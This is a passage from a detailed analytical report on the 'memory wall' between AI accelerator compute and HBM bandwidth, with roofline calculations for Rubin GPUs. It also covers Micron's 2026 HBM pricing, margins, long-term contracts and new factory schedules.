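Sreeramaneni also warned at Hot Chips that memory is too slow for the processors it serves. According to ServeTheHome, his slide showed the computing power of AI accelerators growing about threefold every two years and HBM's bandwidth growing less than twofold. Fireside Alpha reported that in his talk he put bandwidth growth at "more like 2x" and said the memory wall was "maybe getting worse". If computing power triples and bandwidth doubles every two years, the ratio of computing power to bandwidth grows by a factor of 1.5 in two years and about 3.4 in six.

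This claim is separate from the one about silicon. The trade ratio compares HBM with DDR5, while the memory wall compares HBM with processors. HBM could keep up with processors or fall further behind them while still taking three times the silicon of DDR5.

### From 1995 to Micron's slide

William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) summarises their reasoning. If a processor finds 80% of its data in its cache, a small fast memory on the chip, and fetches the other 20% from DRAM, it goes to DRAM once every five operations. If each fetch takes longer than five operations, DRAM limits the computer's speed and a faster processor doesn't help. Wulf and McKee expected computers to reach that point because processor and DRAM speeds were both growing exponentially, with processors improving at a higher rate, and "the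 difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially".

Gholami and colleagues checked the prediction against about 20 years of hardware. They expressed the peak speed of each server processor or accelerator as a multiple of that of the R10000, a 1990s processor, and fitted growth rates by linear regression. Computing power grew 3.0-fold every two years, DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, computing power rose 60,000-fold and DRAM bandwidth 100-fold. Micron's rates are close to these, so the trend on its slide is decades old.

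Ma and Patterson cover a shorter period and use the same number format throughout. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit computing power of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold, or 2.4-fold and 1.8-fold every two years. They expect the gap to keep growing.

### The roofline model

The standard way to tell whether memory or arithmetic limits a job is the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* uses throughout:

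attainable speed = the lesser of peak compute and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of calculations a program does for each byte it reads from memory. Memory limits the program's speed when this number is lower than the processor's peak compute divided by its memory bandwidth. Nvidia lists its Rubin GPU at 17.5 petaflops (17.5 thousand trillion operations per second) for 8-bit numbers and 19.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so memory limits any program that does fewer than 911 operations per byte.

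Gholami and colleagues showed how much reading from memory can slow a model by running two older language models on an Intel server processor. BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 writes one token at a time. The models are about the same size and need about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took far longer because the processor had to read its weights from memory again for every token.

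### Writing text on a Rubin GPU

Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. At 8 bits per weight, it takes up 70 of Rubin's 288 gigabytes, leaving 218 free. Generating each new token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 140 billion in all.

The GPU must also read each conversation's key-value cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives its size as:

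cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per value

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128. At one byte per value, each token adds 164 kilobytes to the cache. The cache therefore takes 0.67 gigabytes for a conversation of 4,096 tokens and 21.5 gigabytes for one of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel.

The table assumes that the GPU reaches its full rated bandwidth and computing power, but real systems do not. The arithmetic includes the work done on the cache.

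| Users and conversation length | Data read per step (GB) | Time to read it (ms) | Time for the arithmetic (ms) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, 4,096 tokens | 71 | 3.7 | 0.009 | 272 | 272 |
| 300 users, 4,096 tokens | 271 | 14.1 | 2.6 | 71 | 21,200 |
| 10 users, 131,072 tokens | 285 | 14.8 | 0.3 | 67 | 670 |

With one user, the program does about two operations per byte, and the arithmetic units are busy 0.2% of the time. When 300 users share each read of the weights, total output rises 78-fold, but the users' caches account for three quarters of the data, and the arithmetic units are still busy less than 20% of the time.

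A bigger batch wouldn't change that, even if the GPU had room for it. As the number of users grows, the weights matter less, and the operations per byte approach the figure for a single conversation's share of the work, about 225, which is well short of 911. With long conversations, ten users fill the memory, and the GPU produces about a thirtieth as many tokens.

Measurements on real systems show the same pattern. The benchmark group MLCommons published results in November for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, but only 32 for each user, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

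### Nvidia's GPUs from A100 to Rubin

Micron's growth rates can be tested against the specifications of Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs. The A100 figures come from Nvidia's specification page. The H100's 8-bit speed and bandwidth come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and most of the B200 figures come from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*. None of the figures are "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers.

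| GPU | Year introduced | 16-bit compute (teraflops) | 8-bit compute (teraflops) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | 8-bit operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 624 | 2.04 | 80 | 306 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 1,980 | 3.3 | 80 | 600 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 2,200 | 5,000 | 8.0 | 192 | 625 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 19.2 | 288 | 911 |

Over these six years the growth rates were:

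| Measure | Growth, A100 to Rubin | Growth every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit compute | 12.8× | 2.3× |
| 8-bit compute | 28× | 3.0× |
| 16-bit compute on A100 to 4-bit on Rubin | 112× | 4.8× |
| Bandwidth per GPU | 9.4× | 2.1× |
| Bandwidth per HBM stack | 5.9× | 1.8× |
| Memory per GPU | 3.6× | 1.5× |

Micron's figure of threefold growth in computing power matches the 8-bit figure almost exactly. Its figure of less than twofold growth in bandwidth is right for a single HBM stack but slightly too low for a whole GPU, because Nvidia went from five stacks to eight. For the whole GPU, the ratio of 8-bit compute to bandwidth rose by a factor of 3.0 in six years, a little less than the 3.4 that Micron's rates imply.

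The result depends somewhat on the starting point. Nvidia first sold the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory and 1.56 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to its *A100 datasheet*. If we start from that version, bandwidth grew 2.3-fold every two years and the gap widened by a factor of 2.3 over the six years.

The gap also widened unevenly. It doubled between the A100 and the H100, hardly changed between the H100 and the B200, and then grew by almost half with Rubin. Someone who checked Micron's claim in 2024 against only the two latest generations would have found almost no support for it.

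Rubin's figure would have been different if Nvidia had kept its earlier bandwidth targets. Nvidia first advertised 13 terabytes per second, then asked memory makers for much faster HBM4 to catch up with a rival GPU from AMD, according to SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported that the target was 22 by January 2026, which SemiAnalysis wrote that suppliers were struggling to reach. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) noted that Nvidia quietly changed its specifications in October. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* gave the new bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, with computing power unchanged. Rubin would have needed about 1,350 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy at 13 terabytes per second, and 795 at 22.

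Memory-bound work has become faster even though the gap has widened. Rubin has 9.4 times the bandwidth of an A100, so it can write text for a single user about 9.4 times as fast. Computing power grew more than bandwidth, so a larger part of it goes unused during this work. In the Llama example, with unlimited memory, an A100 could in principle keep its arithmetic units fully busy in conversations of up to about 2,900 tokens, and Rubin in conversations of up to about 950.

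### What number formats do to the comparison

Processors work faster with shorter numbers, and AI developers have moved from 16 bits to 8 and increasingly to 4. Rubin's 4-bit speed is 112 times the A100's 16-bit speed, or 160 times if one uses Nvidia's headline figure of 50 petaflops, which assumes sparsity. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* makes the general point that operations on different accelerators are no longer the same unit of work.

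But shorter numbers also reduce the load on memory. A 4-bit weight takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit weight, so the same bandwidth delivers four times as many weights. Counting operations per number delivered is therefore fairer than counting operations per byte. The A100 can do 306 operations for each number its memory delivers, whether the numbers have 16, 8 or 4 bits. Rubin can do 417 with 16-bit numbers and 911 with 8-bit or 4-bit ones.

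Computing power therefore rose 112-fold while the rate at which memory delivers numbers rose 38-fold, so the gap widened by a factor of 3.0, the same as for 8-bit numbers. The memory wall got worse because Nvidia put most of Rubin's additional arithmetic into short formats, not because of the move to shorter formats in itself. For 16-bit numbers, the gap grew by only 36% in six years, and it shrank between the B200 and Rubin.

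### Capacity

Memory capacity per GPU has grown much more slowly than bandwidth, so reading the entire memory once takes 15 milliseconds on Rubin, down from 39 on an A100. That helps with speed, but capacity rose only 3.6-fold between the two while 8-bit compute rose 28-fold, which leaves less room for caches than the growth in computing power would call for.

Memory capacity determines how many GPUs a model needs and how many users can share them. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* calculates that the weights of a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit parameters need at least 20 H100s, not counting space for caches. The same weights would need six Rubins.

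Nvidia has reportedly responded to the memory shortage by testing versions of Rubin Ultra, the successor to its Rubin GPU, with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory, a third less than Rubin has (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*). If Nvidia sells such a version, the shortage will have directly made the memory wall worse.

### Models that read less

Model designers have responded mostly by shrinking what the processor has to read. In early language models, each attention head, a part of the model that looks up earlier text, had its own keys and values in the cache. In most newer models, groups of heads share them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the 16-bit cache for 128,000 tokens at 68.7 gigabytes for Llama 2 7B, which doesn't share keys and values, and 17.2 gigabytes for the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, which does. DeepSeek's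 models compress keys and values together, cutting the cache to about a tenth of its unshared size. Sharing already cuts Llama 3 70B's cache to an eighth, so DeepSeek's method would make it only slightly smaller.

Developers can also store the weights in fewer bits. According to the review, one common method, GPTQ, reduces them to three or four bits each with minimal loss of accuracy. In the single-user example, 4-bit weights would nearly double the speed. With 300 users the gain would be only about 15%, because the caches make up most of the traffic.

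Other attention designs keep the full cache in memory but read only the parts that seem relevant to the next token. If the GPU read a sixteenth of the cache at every step for each of the ten users with long conversations, it would read 83 gigabytes instead of 285 and generate text 3.4 times as fast. It still couldn't serve an eleventh user, because the unread parts have to stay in memory in case they are relevant to a later token.

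Sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, use only some of their weights for each token. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion per token, so for one user it reads 3.6 times less than an ordinary model of the same size. In a large batch this advantage mostly disappears, because different tokens need different experts and the processor has to read nearly all of them. Each weight it reads is then used for fewer tokens than in an ordinary model, so it does fewer operations per byte. Ma and Patterson count sparse models among the trends that make the memory problem harder, because developers have used the savings to build much larger models.

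Predicting several tokens at once uses computing power that would otherwise sit idle. A small, fast predictor guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Suppose it guesses three tokens for each of the 300 users and two are right on average. The main model adds one token of its own, so each pass yields three tokens instead of one. The arithmetic takes about 10 milliseconds instead of 2.6, but reading the memory takes 14 anyway, so the checking adds almost no time. The success rate is invented, and the gain shrinks when the text is hard to predict. But this is the only method on the list that works better as computing power grows relative to bandwidth.

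### Separate hardware for reading and writing

With 8-bit weights, processing a prompt of 4,096 tokens takes more than 8,000 operations per byte of weights, so expensive HBM is largely wasted on this step. Many operators therefore use separate GPUs for processing prompts and generating answers.

Keeping the two jobs on the same GPUs works best when users need a quick first word, while splitting them works best when users need the rest of the text quickly. This finding comes from work on TaiChi, a system presented at the SC 2026 supercomputing conference, as reported by Nexithon Technologies. By adjusting between the two arrangements, TaiChi completed up to 40% more requests within its time limits than the better fixed arrangement.

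In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for processing prompts that uses 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 graphics memory instead of HBM. Its bandwidth is only about 2 terabytes per second, but GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*. It would also take less silicon, since by the *Commercial Times*' weights 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 takes as much wafer area as 218 gigabytes of standard DRAM, while the same amount of HBM takes as much as 512 gigabytes.

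Operators can also move idle caches out of HBM. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight B300 GPUs for eight hours at a time, with 512 coding sessions active at once. With HBM alone, 60% of the prompt-reading work was repeated, because the system had discarded the caches for text it had already read. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding shared flash storage for old caches raised output per GPU 3.7-fold and raised the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it had an incentive to choose a workload that suits it, but the workload is realistic because coding agents do return to the same text repeatedly.

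The chip makers Cerebras and Groq tried another approach, avoiding DRAM by keeping the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. Language models soon outgrew the space, and both companies had to add external DRAM, according to Ma and Patterson. Nvidia now sells Groq chips as a complement to HBM. It projects that adding racks of them to its Vera Rubin systems will raise output per megawatt up to 35-fold for models with a trillion parameters or more. Nvidia hadn't yet measured this gain when it published the figure.

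### Whether the gains outrun demand

Measured performance has improved far more than either computing power or bandwidth. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. On work by AI agents, a GB300, which is the B300 GPU in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, scores about 25 times as high as an H100. Its 8-bit computing power is only 2.5 times the H100's, according to Nexithon Technologies. In a group of eight, the same GPU scores about half as high as it does in the rack.

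Much of the difference comes from pooling memory. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes. Eight H200s, which are H100s with more memory, have 1,128 gigabytes in total, so about 41 gigabytes per GPU are left for caches. A rack of 72 GB300s would have about 277 gigabytes left per GPU. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a test in which each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 for each H200.

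Nvidia's own comparisons depend heavily on the speed it chose. According to its developer blog, Vera Rubin produced up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as GB300 at 160 tokens per second per user. Rubin has only about 2.4 times the bandwidth of a Blackwell GPU, so the 30-fold gain most likely means that GB300 can barely reach that speed and serves very few users when it does.

Across all AI chips in use, capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026). If the memory wall were the only factor, capacity would have grown more slowly than compute. But buyers that year were largely replacing H100-generation chips with Blackwell, and the ratio of compute to bandwidth hardly changed between those two generations. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what will happen as Rubin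 spreads.

Demand is rising too. An agent uses about 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to figures from the model marketplace OpenRouter, cited in the Nvidia blog post *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026). Each step of an agent's work becomes part of the input to the next, so its cache keeps growing. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found in *AgentX* that long sessions of this kind now dominate commercial use, and built a benchmark with conversations of up to a million tokens. A single million-token conversation with Llama 3 70B would need 164 gigabytes of cache, more than half of Rubin's memory.

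Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. That helps explain why smaller caches and better software haven't reduced orders for HBM. When operators find a way to serve more users with the same memory, more users are already waiting, and developers offer longer conversations once each one needs less memory.

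### What more bandwidth costs in silicon

Accelerator makers can get more bandwidth in two ways, both of which use more wafers. One is to put more HBM stacks beside each processor. To match the A100's ratio of bandwidth to 8-bit compute, Nvidia's Rubin would need 57 terabytes per second, or about 24 stacks at their present speed instead of eight. The trade ratio would stay the same, because each bit would take no more silicon, but each accelerator would need three times as many HBM wafers. Today's packages also have no room for 24 stacks around the processor.

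The other way is to get more bandwidth from each die, as HBM4 does. The extra circuits take up area, which raises the trade ratio, so Micron can't easily fix one of the two problems without making the other worse.

So far, most of the growth in the world's HBM bandwidth has come from shipping more HBM. Epoch AI puts the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second, growing 4.1-fold a year. Bandwidth per GPU grew about 1.45-fold a year from the A100 to Rubin. If that rate is typical of AI chips, the rest of the growth came from the number of chips, which rose about 2.8-fold a year, and each chip needs its own HBM stacks.

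HBM bandwidth is also getting more expensive. Ma and Patterson found that the price of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. For DDR4, the price per unit of bandwidth fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025. They expect the two memories' prices to keep diverging after the present shortage ends.

Nvidia cut Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13%, from 22 terabytes per second to 19.2. Each wire now has to carry 9.4 gigabits per second instead of about 10.7, which is still above the JEDEC standard's 8. The lower speed should raise yields and so reduce the number of wafers needed per working stack, contrary to the trend Micron warned of.

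## From September 2026: profits, long contracts and new factories

On 30 September 2026 Micron told investors that sharply higher HBM prices for 2027 would narrow the gap between the gross margins of HBM and conventional DRAM. Higher HBM prices would narrow that gap only if HBM had the lower margin, so HBM, which had been taking wafers from DDR5 since 2023, had become less profitable than conventional DRAM, at least as a percentage of sales.

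### When a wafer of HBM pays

A wafer that yields 3,000 gigabytes of DDR5 yields only 1,000 of HBM at a trade ratio of 3. A maker gains by moving the wafer to HBM if, per gigabyte:

HBM price > trade ratio × DDR5 price + extra cost

The extra cost covers the base die, the TSVs, stacking and testing. It excludes the ordinary cost of processing the wafer, because the maker pays that either way.

If HBM sells for five times DDR5's price and the ratio is 3, a wafer of HBM brings in 1.67 times as much as a wafer of DDR5, before the extra cost. If DDR5 prices then triple while a contract fixes the HBM price, the HBM wafer brings in only 0.56 times as much.

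A rising trade ratio also raises the price at which HBM becomes more profitable to make than DDR5. If DDR5 sells for $10 per gigabyte and HBM costs an extra $3 per gigabyte to make (both figures are invented), HBM has to sell for more than $33 per gigabyte at a ratio of 3 and more than $37 at 3.4. If Micron is right about the trend, each generation of HBM has to become more expensive relative to DDR5, or manufacturers would earn more by using its wafers for DDR5.

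Contract timing put HBM at a disadvantage in 2026. Makers usually agree on HBM prices a year ahead and DDR5 prices each quarter. Micron had fixed its 2026 HBM prices by mid-December 2025, but contract prices for conventional DRAM rose about 3.6-fold between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

### Whether HBM still cost five times as much

In its August 2026 report on Micron's talk, Tom's Hardware wrote that HBM costs about five times as much per bit as DDR5. TrendForce had given the same figure in May 2024, but it doesn't match August 2026 prices.

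A 36-gigabyte stack of HBM4 cost about $600 in 2026, or $16.70 per gigabyte, and may cost $1,300 in 2027, or $36.10 per gigabyte, according to the Korea Economic Daily, cited in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026). The Tom's Hardware article itself puts a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit at $392, or $12.25 per gigabyte, so HBM4 cost about 1.4 times as much per gigabyte in 2026. It would have cost five times as much if the kit had been $107, which is close to the kit's price a year earlier.

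The table compares Hart's HBM4 prices with US retail prices for DDR5. The last two columns show the revenue from a wafer of HBM for every dollar of revenue from a wafer of DDR5, before subtracting the extra cost of HBM.

| Prices compared | HBM4 ($/GB) | DDR5 ($/GB) | Price multiple | Revenue at a ratio of 3 | Revenue at a ratio of 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 in 2026, DDR5 in August 2025 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 4.3 | $1.42 | $1.25 |
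| HBM4 in 2026, DDR5 in August 2026 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 1.4 | $0.45 | $0.40 |
| HBM4 in 2027, DDR5 in August 2026 | 36.1 | 12.3 | 2.9 | $0.98 | $0.87 |
| HBM4 in 2027, DDR5 in late November 2026 | 36.1 | 21.1 | 1.7 | $0.57 | $0.50 |

Shop prices include the retailer's margin and the cost of assembling the module, so they overstate what the maker earns from DDR5. This error would have to exceed half the shop price to change the result for August 2026, because at a ratio of 3, HBM4 at $16.70 matches DDR5 at $5.56. Contract prices had also risen faster than shop prices over the previous year.

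Hart's price for 2027 comes from a press report and could be wrong, but other reports agree on the direction. In July, Han (2026) wrote in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that prices could more than double. Han's industry sources pointed to demand for Nvidia's Rubin, the higher cost of making HBM4 and the growing share of DRAM capacity under long-term contracts. 许 claims in *Hot Chips深度* that HBM's spot price has already risen about sevenfold, which is much harder to believe. A sevenfold rise to $600 would mean that a stack once cost $86, or $2.40 per gigabyte, which is less than DDR5 cost before the shortage.

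A doubling of the price also makes revenue forecasts a less reliable guide to wafer demand. In December 2025 Micron expected the HBM market to grow by about 40% a year, to roughly $100 billion in 2028, according to MarketBeat (2025). At the 2027 prices in Hart's report, the market would grow faster than that for a year even if makers shipped the same number of stacks.

### What Micron earned from each business

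Micron's revenue was $54.2 billion in the quarter that ended on 3 September 2026, above the $50 billion it had forecast in June. Revenue was 379% higher than a year earlier, and the gross margin reached 87%. The company forecast revenue of about $61.5 billion for the following quarter.

Micron doesn't publish a margin for HBM, which it reports as part of Cloud Memory, one of its four business units. The gross margins below come from 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026). The operating margins, which also deduct research and overheads, come from Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

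| Business unit | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth from previous quarter | Gross margin | Operating margin | Operating margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Data Center | 18.0 | 56% | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| Cloud Memory | 16.3 | 18% | 83% | 76% | 48% |
| Mobile and Client | 13.1 | 14% | 90% | 88% | 29% |
| Automotive and Embedded | 6.8 | 47% | 84% | 79% | 20% |

Within a year, Cloud Memory went from the highest operating margin of Micron's units to the lowest, although its margin rose by 28 percentage points. The other units' margins rose more because their prices followed the market, while much of Cloud Memory's revenue came from HBM at prices set the year before.

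Micron's business units sell too wide a mix of products for their results to show HBM's margin directly. Cloud Memory also sells low-power DRAM for servers, as Cutress's interview with Vaidyanathan shows, and Micron as a whole earned nearly $10 billion from data-centre flash drives that quarter. Remarks by Micron's managers are therefore better evidence of the reversal. In the AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call that 鲍 gives in *美光电话会*, Mehrotra says that Micron has signed agreements for most of its 2027 HBM at significantly higher prices, bringing HBM's gross margin closer to that of conventional DRAM. The Korean report *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026) gives the same account of the narrowing gap.

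A lower percentage margin doesn't prove that a wafer of HBM earns less money than a wafer of DDR5. Suppose half of Cloud Memory's revenue is HBM and the other half has a margin of 90%, so HBM's margin is 76%. Suppose a DDR5 wafer costs $10 to process and sells for $100 (in scaled-down dollars), for a profit of $90. To earn the same $90 at a 76% margin, an HBM wafer has to sell for $118 and cost $28. The base die, stacking and testing would then cost $18, nearly twice as much as processing the wafer. If they cost less than that, a 76% margin means HBM earned less per wafer than DDR5, as the August prices also indicate.

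### Why the makers raised prices and kept making HBM

Under the break-even rule, makers would have moved wafers back to DDR5 during 2026, but they seem to have used that option mainly to bargain. In July, the headline of Li's DIGITIMES article, *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (2026), described the surge in DDR5 as leverage for raising HBM4 prices. HBM buyers know that makers could earn more from DDR5, so they have to offer enough to keep makers producing HBM.

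All three makers planned to produce more HBM. SK hynix expected its HBM4 shipments to accelerate in the second half of 2026. Chen (2026), in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*, reported that market watchers expected Samsung to expand production on its 1c node for HBM4 and raise its price in 2027, and thought Samsung could overtake SK hynix in HBM that year. Micron's HBM revenue grew faster than its total revenue in the summer quarter. In October, 박 (2026), in *범용D램 공급난 내년 지속… 삼전닉스 가격협상력 커진다*, still described capacity as concentrated on HBM and reported a forecast that conventional DRAM would stay short through 2027.

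Signed contracts explain part of this, since Micron had already committed all its HBM for 2026. Micron is also developing a custom version of HBM4E with Nvidia. If it cut Nvidia's supply during a shortage, it might lose that business when DDR5 prices fall.

Another reason is that memory prices react sharply to supply. Suppose a maker has a quarter of the world's DRAM wafers and, like the other makers, uses a fifth of its wafers for HBM. If it alone moves a quarter of its HBM wafers to DDR5, the world's supply of conventional DRAM rises by 1.6%. Under the earlier invented assumption that a 10% higher price cuts purchases by 2%, prices fall by about 7.5%. The maker sells 6% more conventional DRAM but earns 2% less from it, and it also loses the HBM revenue.

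So the break-even rule, which takes the DDR5 price as given, suits a small maker better than one of the big three. When a large maker uses wafers for HBM, it also supports the price of the ordinary memory it still sells by limiting supply. Each maker can decide to do this without any agreement with the others. Long contracts at fixed prices would weaken the effect, because a drop in market prices would not change what those buyers pay.

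Micron's Mobile and Client unit, which sells to PC and phone makers, had the highest operating margin of the four units, yet it was the only one that shipped less memory than in the previous quarter. This also suggests that Micron gave priority to data-centre customers it expects to keep, rather than to the sales with the highest current percentage margin.

### What the long-term agreements guarantee

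In a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed volume whether or not it still wants the memory. By 30 September Micron had signed 26 such contracts, which it calls strategic customer agreements. The main terms, as 鲍 reports them, were:

- Customers still owed about $150 billion for memory that Micron had yet to deliver.
- They had made $32 billion of financial commitments, mostly cash deposits, up from more than $22 billion in June.
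- Micron expected the agreements to cover over 35% of its revenue until 2030, and some run to 2031.
- Three quarters of the expected revenue had a pricing framework, in most cases with a floor and a ceiling. The parties will negotiate the rest periodically at market prices.

A price floor and ceiling split the risk between the memory maker and the customer. Suppose they are $6 and $14 per gigabyte. If the market price is $20, the customer pays $14, and if it falls to $4, the customer pays $6. Between the two limits, the customer pays the market price but still has a secured supply of memory.

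The deposits appear on Micron's balance sheet, which showed $12.9 billion of long-term liabilities to customers under contracts on 3 September, up from $568 million a quarter earlier, according to 财联社. A customer that has paid in advance has more reason to keep its contract. But $32 billion is only about a fifth of $150 billion, and a cloud company in trouble could still ask Micron for easier terms, as buyers with long contracts tend to do when market prices collapse.

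The guaranteed $150 billion is surprisingly small. If Micron's revenue stayed at the pace it forecasts for the autumn, it would total $246 billion a year, or nearly $1 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Contracts covering 35% of that would bring in $344 billion, including $258 billion under a pricing framework. Micron may be counting only the minimum prices, or it may expect lower revenue in later years. Either way, the guaranteed sum is well below what the same share of sales would bring in at present prices, so the contracts would soften a slump but not prevent one.

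Samsung's contracts appear to cover even more of its output. According to EconoTimes' *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output* (2026), the brokerage estimated in October that customers had booked 80% of Samsung's planned memory output for 2027, with five-year agreements covering 70% of its conventional DRAM and flash and other commitments covering all of its HBM. These figures are consistent only if HBM makes up a third of the total. HBM's share of bits is far smaller, so KB was probably counting revenue or wafers, or rounding generously. SK hynix had signed long-term deals with ten customers by late July.

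These contracts reduce the makers' freedom to respond to prices. Customers have already committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output, and most of its current negotiations concern 2028. Micron can apply the break-even rule only to the uncommitted output. The agreements for conventional DRAM may protect the DDR5 buyers who signed them from losing wafers to HBM. A small PC maker without a contract has to compete for the uncommitted output, which is less than a quarter of the total.

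### When new capacity arrives

Factories take so long to build that those approved after prices rose in late 2025 will add little supply before 2028. The analyst Jim Handy estimates the delay at about two years even on an aggressive schedule, according to 许. He also notes that makers had built almost no large new DRAM capacity for more than a decade, because growth in supply had come from denser chips.

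Micron's schedule on 30 September was:

| Site | What it adds | First output |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | HBM packaging | Early 2027 |
| Idaho, first factory | DRAM wafers | Mid-2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | Memory shipments | Mid-2027 |
| Idaho, second factory | DRAM wafers | Late 2028 |
| Hiroshima, Japan | Space for newer DRAM nodes | Late 2028 |
| New York, first factory | DRAM wafers | 2030 |

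In December 2025, Micron had already brought the first Idaho factory forward to mid-2027. A new factory usually doesn't contribute significantly until several quarters after its first wafers, so most of Idaho's effect will come in 2028.

Two of these projects do little for the supply of DDR5. Hiroshima's expansion will make room for newer nodes, which need more processing steps per wafer, so it will raise output mainly through denser chips. The Singapore plant will stack and package HBM but won't make wafers. If packaging has been limiting HBM output, the plant will let Micron turn more of its existing wafers into HBM, leaving fewer for everything else until the Idaho factory is running.

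The other makers also plan to expand in this period. SK hynix announced in 2024 that it would finish M15X, a DRAM plant in Cheongju, in November 2025 and the first factory of a new complex at Yongin in May 2027. Samsung decided in November 2025 to go ahead with a fifth production line at Pyeongtaek, which is due to start operating in 2028. In its December 2025 prospectus for a Shanghai listing, CXMT proposed to raise 29.5 billion yuan and spend most of it on better production lines and technology. CXMT matters more for DDR5 than for HBM. Any conventional memory it adds can replace some of what the big three have diverted, at least for customers free to buy Chinese chips.

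Spending on later projects is still rising. Micron plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year and more in the second, after planning $27 billion for all of 2026. Most of the increase will go into buildings, which chipmakers need before they can install machines. Murphy justified building so early by citing the long-term agreements, which show Micron what customers will want years ahead.

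### Shortage until 2028, or a glut

Micron expects memory to be in shorter supply in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. In June it told investors that it could not see when supply would catch up, according to Fortune (2026). Mehrotra said the same in September, even after counting the cleanrooms that the whole industry plans to add. He also expected HBM demand to grow faster than conventional DRAM demand through 2028, which would keep pressure on wafer supply even if the trade ratio stopped rising.

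The past year gives his forecast some support. In December 2025 Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more DRAM bits in 2026. By September it expected growth in the mid-twenties, yet the shortage had become worse because demand had exceeded expectations by more than supply had. Micron also reported that memory per server was growing slightly less than it had expected, because memory was scarce. Some of that demand should return when supply improves.

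Handy has changed his emphasis too. In 2024 he warned that AI purchases would end in oversupply, but by August 2026 he was stressing how slowly the industry can respond. He also argues that more efficient software won't cut orders. If a new technique cuts the memory needed for a job to a sixth, he expects cloud companies to process six times as many tokens on the same budget. That is plausible as long as the budgets hold, but the pessimists dispute that they will.

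TrendForce bases its forecast that contract prices will fall in 2028 more on data-centre financing and American policy than on new factories, but the factories could make such a fall much worse. Those in Idaho, Tongluo and Yongin should all be increasing output in 2028, just as Samsung's new line starts, and none of the makers can easily cancel a nearly finished building. Under the sensitivity used above, supplying 5% more than buyers want at current prices would lower the price by 22%.

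High margins make overbuilding more likely. At a gross margin of 87%, memory that sells for $100 costs Micron $13 to make. If its price fell by 78%, to $22, Micron would still earn the 41% adjusted margin it had in fiscal 2025, a good year by past standards. A memory maker with margins this high has little reason to delay a factory because prices might fall by a third.

The forecasts mostly agree for 2027 but differ for 2028. Micron knows more about its customers' orders, but customers who fear a shortage order too much, and Micron has an interest in its forecast being believed because it is selling long contracts. TrendForce has no such interest, but it badly underestimated the price rises. A shortage through 2027 looks likely. The outcome in 2028 depends mainly on whether cloud companies keep increasing their spending, which signed memory contracts don't guarantee.

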